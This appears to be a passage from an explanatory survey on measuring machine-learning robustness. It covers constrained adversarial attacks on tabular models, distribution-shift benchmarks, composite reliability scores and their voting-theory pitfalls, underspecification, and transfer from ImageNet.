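TabularBench covers more than 200 models, so it can show whether constraints change their ranking. Simonetto and colleagues trained five neural network architectures for tabular data, with and without adversarial training, and with or without extra synthetic rows from six methods. The five datasets cover loans, botnet traffic, malware, phishing and survival in intensive care.

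TabularBench's main attack, CAA, combines CAPGD and MOEVA. CAPGD follows the gradient, as projected gradient descent does on images, but it also penalises broken constraints in its loss and repairs rows along the way. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that evolves a population of altered rows over 100 generations, keeping those that come closest to a wrong prediction with a small change and few broken constraints. The change to a row is usually limited to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. If an attack produces an invalid row, TabularBench counts the attempt as a failure.

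The loan data show what an attack without knowledge of the constraints can miss. These are the networks with ordinary training and no synthetic rows:

| Network | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under unconstrained attack (%) | Under constraint-aware attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
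| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |

The unconstrained attack did not measurably change accuracy, so its column shows the same accuracy as without an attack. A lender relying on that column would rank STG last, although STG is the only one of the five models with much resistance to a valid attack.

The detailed results allow the same comparison on the other datasets, apart from malware, where nearly every network resisted the attacks:

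| Dataset | Pairs of networks in the same order |
|---|---|
| Loans | 3 of 10 |
| Phishing | 4 of 10 |
| Botnet traffic | 4 of 9 |
| Intensive care | 8 of 10 |

In total, 19 of 39 pairs keep their order, about what chance would give. TabularBench gives two constrained results for STG on the intensive-care data, 63.8% and 50.3%. With the lower figure, the last row would be 6 of 9. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated under ordinary training. The intensive-care data are an exception even in their results, with a correlation of 0.62 across ordinarily trained networks, including those with synthetic data.

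Adversarial training changes the ranking of the networks again. On the loan data, it raises TabTransformer's score under the constraint-aware attack from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from 0.0% to 63.0%, but lowers STG's from 53.6% to 12.1%. Rankings can also change with the attack budget. On the phishing data, an adversarially trained TabNet scores 91.8% without synthetic rows and 89.9% with the best kind of synthetic rows. When the budget grows tenfold, the version without synthetic rows drops to 0%, while the version with them stays above 40%.

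TabularBench's percentages have an unusual meaning, because the benchmark attacks only rows from the class that an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans that a lender should reject. A false alarm costs a model nothing. Two adversarially trained STG networks for the loan data show the consequence:

| Synthetic rows | Robust accuracy on the attacked class (%) | Ordinary accuracy on all loans (%) |
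|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 81.2 | 50.5 |
| CutMix | 36.2 | 75.8 |

The network with the higher robustness score flags 83% of bad loans, but most of the loans it flags are good ones. On the intensive-care data, several networks reach perfect robust accuracy by giving every patient the same label, which is right for only 9% of patients. Simonetto and colleagues leave such networks out of their main comparisons, but less extreme cases remain on the leaderboard. In June 2024, the top STG entry for botnet traffic had a robust accuracy of 98.3% and raised about 78 false alarms for every correct one.

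This also complicates one of the benchmark's more encouraging results. On the loan data, the correlation between accuracy with and without an attack rises from 0.15 under ordinary training to 0.76 under adversarial training. Both accuracies are measured only on the attacked class, so some of the correlation may just reflect how readily each network predicts that class.

### Trees need different attacks

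Decision trees have no useful gradient because a tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses one of its thresholds, and then it jumps. An attack that estimates gradients from small changes to the input therefore usually gets zero, as with the rounding defence that misled CLEVER.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured the effect on cybersecurity classifiers for four datasets. Their Robustness Index is the mean accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, or the area under the robustness curve divided by the largest budget. They compared ZOO with HopSkipJump and with Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients:

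| Dataset | Model | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | Random forest | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 (network traffic) | XGBoost | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | Random forest | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | XGBoost | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
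| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | Random forest | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | XGBoost | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

ZOO ranks XGBoost above the random forest on all four datasets. Square Attack, the strongest of the three in every row, reverses that order on three of them. The reversal is clear for phishing, where the gap is 43 points. With only 300 test rows, the smaller gaps for connected devices and encrypted traffic could be sampling error. (The study's text gives 0.949 instead of 0.806 for ZOO against the random forest on UNSW-NB15, but a separate table gives 0.809.)

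More computation doesn't correct ZOO's overestimate. When Rajhans and Khawarev increased its steps on the phishing data from 20 to 200, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920. They also repeated the main comparison with five random seeds. The average gap between ZOO and Square Attack for XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, so chance in a single run doesn't explain the overestimate.

ZOO also found no adversarial rows for the CatBoost detector in the AURORA study, and its zeros count towards the average score. Leaving ZOO out would lower the constrained average from 65 to about 54 and change AURORA's label from "robust" to "moderately robust".

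Attack settings also matter when testing neural networks on tables. Rajhans and Khawarev first ran projected gradient descent with ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. FGSM, a simpler attack that uses the whole budget in one step, did more damage. The network's index on UNSW-NB15 was 0.761 under projected gradient descent and 0.713 under FGSM. With steps of 0.10, projected gradient descent lowered the index to 0.674, so keeping the small steps would have overstated the network's robustness by almost nine points.

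Training on attacked rows can also change the ranking of models. After such training, XGBoost's index for phishing under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while the random forest's fell from 0.769 to 0.720, possibly because the attacks in its training were too strong for a model that already had some resistance.

Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that none of the attacks in their study enforces validity constraints. For UNSW-NB15, they also replaced text categories such as the protocol with code numbers and rescaled them. An attack can therefore move a protocol to a value between two codes, which could account for some of the collapse under Square Attack. The indices may be too low because impossible rows count as successful attacks, or too high because a better search would find more errors. The ranking of attacks is more trustworthy than any model's exact index.

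### Shift in tables

Shift without an attacker doesn't raise the problem of impossible rows, since the new rows come from real people and events. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In each one, the test rows come from a different group, place or institution than the training rows. The table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned tree ensemble, XGBoost or LightGBM, lost on some of them:

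| Prediction | What differs in the new data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

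The losses show that there is no typical amount to subtract from an accuracy score. They can't be used to estimate how often tabular data shift in practice, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks where strong models had a statistically significant gap.

Across all tasks and 19 methods, accuracy before the shift correlated with accuracy after it (0.81). No method consistently beat the standard ones. Methods designed for robustness to shift could narrow the gap between the two accuracies, but they lowered accuracy on unshifted data.

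A correlation between accuracy before and after a shift, computed over many tasks, is weak evidence about which model to choose for one task. Suppose model A's accuracy falls from 90% to 88% on an easy task and from 70% to 66% on a hard one, while model B's falls from 92% to 86% and from 72% to 64%. The correlation across the four results is 0.98, because both models do better on the easy task before and after the shift. Yet on each task, model B is more accurate than model A before the shift and less accurate after it.

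Gardner and colleagues could explain 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift by also accounting for the change in how common each label is. This is partly because accuracy is an average that depends on the mix of labels. An owner who could estimate the new mix could forecast accuracy much better, but TableShift assumes nothing about the new data is known in advance. The methods it tested for handling this label shift did not remove the problem.

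### When the relation itself changes

Miller and colleagues found close lines between accuracy before and after a shift mostly on images. Such a line is harder to count on when P(Y|X), the relation between features and labels, changes. Consider a lender with two equally large groups of applicants. One model predicts repayment for everyone, and a more detailed model predicts repayment for group 1 and default for group 2:

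| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 repays (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Group 2 repays (%) | 30 | 80 |
| Accuracy of the simple model (%) | 60 | 85 |
| Accuracy of the detailed model (%) | 80 | 55 |

The detailed model was better because it had learned something true about group 2, and it became worse when that stopped being true. More generally, suppose two models disagree about a group that makes up a share w of rows and whose rows have probability p of being labelled "yes". The model that predicts "yes" gains w(2p − 1) in accuracy over the other. A covariate shift changes w, which makes the gain larger or smaller but can't change its sign. A change in P(Y|X) can move p across one half and turn the gain into a loss.

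Tables are prone to changes in P(Y|X) because they often leave out important causes of the outcome. A photograph of a dog shows what is needed to label it, but whether a loan is repaid can depend on next year's job market, which isn't in the application. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Jiashuo Liu and colleagues introduced WhyShift, a benchmark that separates changes in the features from changes in P(Y|X). They argue that changes in P(Y|X) are more common in the tabular data they studied, and that when these occur, accuracy before the shift is a much less reliable guide to accuracy after it.

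Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, found that a close line can also be misleading for models that learn from text embeddings. The method turns each row into a sentence, passes the sentence to a language model, and trains a classifier on the list of numbers the language model returns. The researchers trained seven families of models to predict whether working adults in California earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested the models on people from four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained each of the 934 combinations of model and settings once on the original table and once on the output of each of four language models.

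Many of the embedding models collapsed, giving every person, or nearly every person, the same label. With one of the language models, 34 of 96 simple neural networks collapsed on both California and Puerto Rico. A collapsed model's accuracy equals the share of people who have the label it always predicts, so all such models land on the same point on a graph of accuracy before the shift against accuracy after it.

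Collapsed models can raise R² sharply, as an invented example shows. Under a shift, the accuracies of four working models go from 78% to 70%, 80% to 70%, 78% to 74%, and 80% to 74%. Their accuracies before and after the shift are uncorrelated, so R² is 0. Adding six collapsed models that all go from 59% to 90% raises R² to 0.98. The fitted line now connects the two groups, but it still can't help anyone choose among the working models.

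Mattioli and colleagues saw this pattern in one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, where about 62% of the models had collapsed. The embedding models had a clearly higher R² than the models trained on the original table, but the ones that had not collapsed did not fall close to a line. The collapsed models were among the most accurate in Puerto Rico because most people in the data there earned less than $50,000. Replacing accuracy with macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight, exposed part of the problem, but some misleading correlations remained.

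The study covers one prediction task and six regions, so it can't show how common the problem is. Random forests sometimes collapsed on the original table too, so embeddings aren't the only cause. Collapse is at least easy to detect without labelled data. An owner can count how often each model predicts each label in the new setting and remove the models that always give the same answer before fitting a line.

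## Can several measures be combined into one fair score?

The area under a robustness curve combines results for many perturbation budgets, and AURORA combines three effects of the same attacks. A more ambitious score would combine different properties, such as resistance to attacks and accuracy under shift. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) proposed one with five components, the holistic reliability score, in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*.

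### Five properties in one average

Each component is a number from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Property | How it becomes a number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Share of correct predictions on unshifted images |
| Robustness to shift | Accuracy under shift divided by ordinary accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Robustness to attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack (ℓ∞ budget 3/255) divided by ordinary accuracy |
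| Calibration | 1 − (average calibration error / 0.5) |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Average success of four detection methods |

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Calibration error is the typical gap between the two. A two-class model that is always certain but right only half the time has a calibration error of 0.5. The last component measures how often a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

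The overall score is a weighted average of the five measures. Corso and colleagues say the application should determine the weights, but they used equal weights throughout. They scored 521 models, including 287 they had trained themselves, on three tasks: recognising 182 animal species in wildlife photographs, recognising 62 kinds of land use in satellite images, and finding breast cancer in the Camelyon17 tissue images.

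Several methods raised more than one component. Averaged over the three tasks, the best ensemble of up to five models scored 0.12 higher than the best ordinarily trained model. The best model trained on randomly altered images and the best fine-tuned pretrained model each scored about 0.08 higher. Ensembles improved everything except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adversarial training was the only method that consistently made models much more resistant to attack. These comparisons use the best model in each group, which favours groups with more models.

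The overall score can also rise when no prediction changes. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, generally improved calibration and left the other components almost unchanged. If it raised calibration from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall score would rise by 0.08, as much as the average gain from fine-tuning.

A useless model can score well too. Suppose a model for a balanced two-class task labels every image "healthy" with 50% confidence. Its ordinary accuracy is 0.5. It loses no accuracy under shift or attack, so both ratios are 1, and its calibration is perfect. Its detection score is 0.5, so the average of the five scores is 0.80.

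### Why independence cuts both ways

Corso and colleagues found little relation between the five components. Across the three tasks, R² was 0.2 or lower for 26 of the 30 pairs (ten per task). R² between robustness to shift and robustness to attack never exceeded 0.02. The clearest exception was that models more robust to shift tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks.

Some of this independence comes from how they analysed the data. They subtracted the average for each group of training methods before calculating the correlations, so the results describe differences between models trained in similar ways. They also divided accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy, which removes much of the usual link between the two. On the wildlife and satellite images, accuracy under shift rose with ordinary accuracy.

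If the five components are independent, each adds information that the others lack, so all five are worth measuring. But averaging them loses most of that information. If they vary equally, the average accounts for only a fifth of the variation in each (1/k for k components). If all five rose and fell together, the average would describe each of them well, but measuring one would be enough. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses detail and describe their score as one tool among others.

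Equal weights also don't give the components equal influence on the ranking. Suppose the five components are independent, and across a pool of models attack scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 while the other four each have a standard deviation of 0.05. Differences in attack scores then account for 80% of the variance in the average. The choice of units also acts as a weight, since dividing calibration error by 1 instead of 0.5 would halve its effect on the overall score.

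### One metric for every kind of image

Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, takes the opposite approach and applies one metric to five kinds of test image: ordinary, corrupted, attacked, from classes the model never learned, and unrecognisable, such as random blobs. The model may reject an image if its confidence is too low. The metric, called the detection accuracy rate, is

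DAR = (images accepted and labelled correctly + images rejected that the model would have labelled wrongly) / all images.

For an image from an unknown class, every available label is wrong, so only rejection counts as correct. The rejection threshold is the same for all five kinds of image, and it lets the model accept 95% of the ordinary images it classifies correctly. The final score is the average DAR over the five kinds.

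Spratling uses one metric mainly because, he argues, averaging results measured in different units is meaningless. This objection applies to the holistic reliability score. He also argues that the usual tests for rejecting unknown classes are too lenient, because they allow a separate threshold for each dataset and would give a high score to a model that labels every accepted image at random.

He tested five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other patterns, and RegMixup adds blends of two training images:

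| Training | Ordinary (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attacked (%) | New classes (%) | Unrecognisable (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Added noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| PixMix | 92.9 | 85.4 | 5.6 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 74.3 |
| RegMixup | 93.3 | 82.2 | 14.8 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 69.9 |

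PixMix has the highest mean but makes the right decision on fewer than 6% of attacked images. The adversarially trained network does best under attack but accepts most of the unrecognisable images, so an attacker could fool it with random patterns. Spratling says the ranking is similar when the threshold accepts 99% of correctly classified ordinary images. That is true of the top two, but the standard network falls from third to last.

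The figures for attacked images may be too high. AutoAttack tries only to change the label, and the model may reject the attacked image because its confidence is low. An attack that also tried to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label might lower the figures.

A later revision of the paper applies the benchmark to leading models from RobustBench in November 2024. The best mean was 77.4%, for a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Spratling also tested six models on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The transformer XCiT-L12 had the highest mean of the six, at 60.3%, although it was ninth on the RobustBench list for ℓ∞ attacks. The top model on that list had a mean of 53.2% and made the wrong decision on 94% of unrecognisable images.

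That reversal depends on the unrecognisable images, one of the five kinds of image. Without them, XCiT-L12 would again average 60.3%, but the RobustBench leader would average 65.0%. A common metric makes the results comparable, but someone still has to decide which kinds of image to include and how much weight to give each.

### What weights and averages do

Suppose model A scores 0.60 under attack and 0.40 under shift, and model B scores 0.30 and 0.65. With equal weights, A leads by 0.50 to 0.475. With weights of 0.4 for attack and 0.6 for shift, B leads by 0.51 to 0.48. The two models tie when attack has a weight of 5/11, or about 45%, so people who disagree slightly about how much attacks matter can rank the models differently.

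The rule for combining the scores matters as well. The next table adds model C, which scores 0.20 under attack and 0.50 under shift and is worse than B on both:

| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.350 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.510 | 0.380 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.490 | 0.442 | 0.316 | A |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
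| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |

The arithmetic mean lets a ten-point gain on one measure offset a ten-point loss on another. The minimum does not allow this. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, lies between them because a low score lowers it sharply.

Another advantage of the geometric mean is that rescaling a measure doesn't change the ranking. Suppose a tester divides all shift scores by 0.80, the best result so far, but leaves attack scores unchanged. A's shift score becomes 0.50 and B's 0.81, so B now leads on the arithmetic mean, by 0.556 to 0.550. A still leads on the geometric mean. The disadvantage is that small differences near zero count heavily. A rise from 1% to 2% has as much effect as a rise from 40% to 80%.

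In Spratling's results for five networks, the winner depends on the rule used to combine the scores. PixMix has the highest arithmetic mean. RegMixup has the highest geometric mean, at 58.9%, followed by the network trained with added noise at 58.0% and PixMix at 52.2%. The network trained with added noise has the highest minimum, at 29.6%, which is twice RegMixup's.

Which rule to use can depend on what the score is for. Spratling's mean is the share of correct decisions when a network sees equal numbers of each kind of image. As with the choice of attack, the minimum is more relevant if an attacker can choose the kind of image.

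### What voting theory proves

Mean rank avoids the problem of units, because first place means the same on any scale. But it makes the result depend on which other models are included. Without C, models A and B tie, because each comes first once. Adding C puts B in the lead, because C beats A under shift but doesn't beat B on either measure. If the third model instead scored 0.45 under attack and 0.35 under shift, it would beat B under attack and never beat A, so A would lead. In both cases, the order of A and B depends on a third model that nobody should choose, since one of them beats it on both measures.

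Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, explains why this is hard to avoid. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each measure as a voter. Both apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three models and two measures, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

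- It turns every possible set of rankings into a consistent overall ranking, in which A is ahead of C whenever A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C.
- If every measure puts A ahead of B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single measure always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two models.

Mean rank violates the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to an arithmetic mean of scores, which uses the size of each score as well as the order, so adding C doesn't change the averages of A and B. But averaging assumes that scores are comparable across measures. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that differences in scale or difficulty can be a reason to reject that assumption.

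The problem is common in practice. Gordienko and colleagues studied results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. In world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

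Majority voting avoids this because it compares two models only by how many measures favour each, whatever other models are present. But it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched over sets of three measures and found at least one such cycle in each of 51 subjects.

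Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real measures often follow a pattern. One helpful pattern is single-peakedness, where the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the further away they are. With an odd number of such measures, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking and satisfies Arrow's other conditions.

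Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of the roughly 199,000 cases that Gordienko and colleagues tested, compared with 67% for random rankings. Each case involved only three to five models. Voting was consistent in 100% of cases that combined three measures of accuracy, but in 81% of those that combined one measure of accuracy with two of efficiency. Majority voting is therefore most likely to give a consistent ranking when the measures nearly agree and there is the least need to combine them.

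Zhang and Hardt found a similar trade-off across seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the ranking of models varied between a benchmark's tasks, the more sensitive its overall ranking was to irrelevant changes. In their research group's accompanying software, *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024), such changes include adding weak models and altering a metric in ways that shouldn't matter. An overall ranking based on robustness measures as independent as those of Corso and colleagues is likely to be among the less stable ones.

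Combined rankings can be stable, especially with many voters. *Better than Average* (2021) compares language systems by their wins on individual test items. It looked for cases where adding a third system removed another's lead, and found none with more than ten items. A stable ranking can still be a poor guide. Majority voting over Spratling's five kinds of image gives a consistent ranking, with PixMix first and adversarial training last. But the vote counts only the kinds of image on which each network does better, so the size of PixMix's 63-point deficit under attack does not affect the result.

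### Profiles, Pareto fronts and stated weights

The simplest alternative is a profile, which reports every measure side by side. A buyer can then require a minimum on each, such as 50% accuracy under attack, before comparing the models that remain. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) uses a profile of two scores for models that predict how road users will move. The quality score compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that ignores the map and other road users, and the stability score measures how well the model keeps its usual performance when the data shift. In a test with many irrelevant road users, the naive predictor scored 0.954 for stability and 1.0 for quality, while the Wayformer model scored 0.917 and 3.1. A score based on stability alone would therefore have favoured the naive predictor, a far worse model.

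A Pareto front excludes any model that nobody should choose because another model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the invented example, A and B are on the front and C is not, because B beats it on both measures. Finding the front requires no weights or common units, and adding a weak model can't remove a better one from it.

The front becomes less useful as the number of independent measures grows, because more models end up on it. Among 20 models with random, independent scores, an average of 3.6 are on the front with two measures and 14 with five. All five of Spratling's networks are on the front, though the standard network is included only because it beats PixMix by 0.3 points on ordinary images.

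Gordienko and colleagues suggest a different shortlist. If majority voting gives no consistent ranking, they look for a model that beats every other one in a direct comparison. If there is none, they keep the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and the user chooses from that group based on what matters most in their application. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection. They found a consistent ranking on 40 datasets, a single winner on another 21, and a shorter list on 18 of the remaining 19.

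A buyer who still needs one number can calculate a score for a particular use and publish the weights. With Spratling's metric, the weights can be the expected share of each kind of image. For a photo-sorting service where 70% of images are expected to be ordinary, 25% corrupted and 5% from new classes, PixMix scores 90.8% and adversarial training scores 82.4%. For a filter against banned images where 30% are expected to be ordinary, 20% corrupted and 50% attacked, PixMix scores 47.7% and adversarial training scores 76.0%. If some errors are more serious than others, the buyer can multiply each share by a number for how serious an error on that kind of image would be. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate the score if the separate results are also available.

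## Does any score predict reliability in deployment?

A score can have sensible, published weights and still fail to predict how a model will behave in use. The most direct test would record the scores of many models before release and compare them with the models' accuracy in the field a year later. Several studies test parts of that comparison by retraining the same model, moving models to practical tasks and new sites, or examining what real attackers do.

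### The same recipe, different models

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights, and a number called the random seed fixes them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with the same data, design and settings, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from the very large JFT-300M image collection. These copies differed only in the random choices of the last stage of training. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary images, on the strongest level of four ImageNet-C corruptions, and on ObjectNet:

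| Test images | ResNet-50: mean (%) | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean (%) | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50s would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images, but 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary images gave almost no indication of which copies would do well on corrupted ones. Accuracy under one corruption was also a poor predictor of accuracy under another, so the copy that does best on pixelated images wouldn't reliably do better than the others on blurred ones.

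D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that are equally accurate on ordinary test data. This problem differs from the shortcuts in the background experiments. If relying on water is the most accurate way to recognise ducks in the training data, every copy of a network should learn to do it. When training is underspecified, relying on water and relying on shape might be equally accurate, and which one a network learns can depend on the random seed.

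The size of these differences limits what a buyer can learn from a published score. BiT leads ResNet-50 by 36 points on pixelated images, so a different choice of seed is unlikely to reverse their order. But suppose two designs are as variable as ResNet-50 and a researcher trains one network of each. The difference between their scores on pixelated images would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points even if the designs were equally good, so a two-point lead would be very weak evidence that one is better.

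Copies with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images, although the standard deviation of their ObjectNet accuracy was only 0.2 points. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must be between two wrong answers, since the networks were right on only about a quarter of those images.

In the medical example, a network looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Clinics use different cameras, so the network has to work with cameras that were not represented in its training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the final training stage, and tested them on four types of camera from the training data and one new type. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased eye scores higher than a randomly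 chosen healthy one.

AUC varied more between the copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and a smaller sample can produce such a difference by chance. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this and still found a significant difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that referred patients at a predicted risk of 30% could therefore refer different numbers of them depending on which copy it used.

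The result covers one new type of camera, so it can't show how often such differences arise. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions was less conclusive. For one of the four skin types tested, accuracy varied more between ten copies than chance would suggest (p = 0.03), but four tests would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time by chance alone.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trains sets of models with similar ordinary accuracy but different behaviour under shift. It warns that even high accuracy under shift "might happen by accident in an underspecified setting". A robustness score therefore applies only to the trained network on which it was measured, and anyone who retrains that network, or only its final stage, has to measure the score again.

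### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Many owners do train further. They choose a public network, often by its ImageNet accuracy, and adapt it to their own labelled images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether this is a good way to choose. They took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, tuned each one carefully on six practical tasks, and measured how performance on the task rose with ImageNet accuracy. For networks above 70% on ImageNet, the results were:

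| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The gains are in points on each task's own measure, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On four of the six tasks, ten more points on ImageNet brought a gain of half a point or less.

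Performance can also stop rising because a task has no room left for improvement, so Fang and colleagues compared their networks with the winners of public competitions on the same data. The eye disease task was scored by agreement with clinicians' grades, where 1 is perfect. The winning team reached 0.936 with extra data and a combination of models. With larger images, more varied training images and extra data, Fang and colleagues reached 0.896 with ResNet-50 and 0.890 with the deeper ResNet-152. The task still had room for improvement, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50 despite its higher ImageNet accuracy.

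The range of accuracies tested may explain why these results seem to conflict with the *ImageNot* experiment, where nine designs kept their ImageNet order on a very different dataset. Those designs scored from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet, and Fang and colleagues also found strong upward trends on the practical tasks across their own full range. The trends became much less certain above 70%, the range a buyer would choose from. The source of the images may matter too. Earlier work had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets, but Fang and colleagues found that all 12 came from the web, as ImageNet did.

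The study concerns transfer rather than distribution shift, because every network was trained on labelled examples of the new task. Fang and colleagues contrast it with the close linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, for networks tested without further training. Ordinary accuracy can therefore be a good guide to how a finished network will handle re-collected images, even when it is a poor guide to which network to adapt to a new task.

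### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. Five of them show how much performance standard models lost:

| Task | What is new | Measure | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animal species | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
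| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Finding heads of wheat | Region and growing season | Average accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | Project | Accuracy on key terms (%) | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 gives all species equal weight.

Such a loss is hard to measure because the new data may simply be more difficult. North American wheat fields, for example, could be so densely planted that even a model trained on them would miss many wheat heads. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues tested both models on the same new images. The model in the "familiar" column had trained on a mixture that included images from the new setting, and the other had not. The 13.7-point gap for wheat is therefore due to the missing training data, not harder images. For tumours, the two figures come from different hospitals'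 images, so some of the 22.9-point gap could reflect a difference in difficulty.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets where standard models lost a lot of performance, so these losses are not typical of all real shifts. They also looked at shifts where performance barely changed, including recognising objects from self-driving cars in new locations and classifying Yelp reviews from new users and later years. A model's performance may therefore drop a great deal or hardly at all under new conditions.

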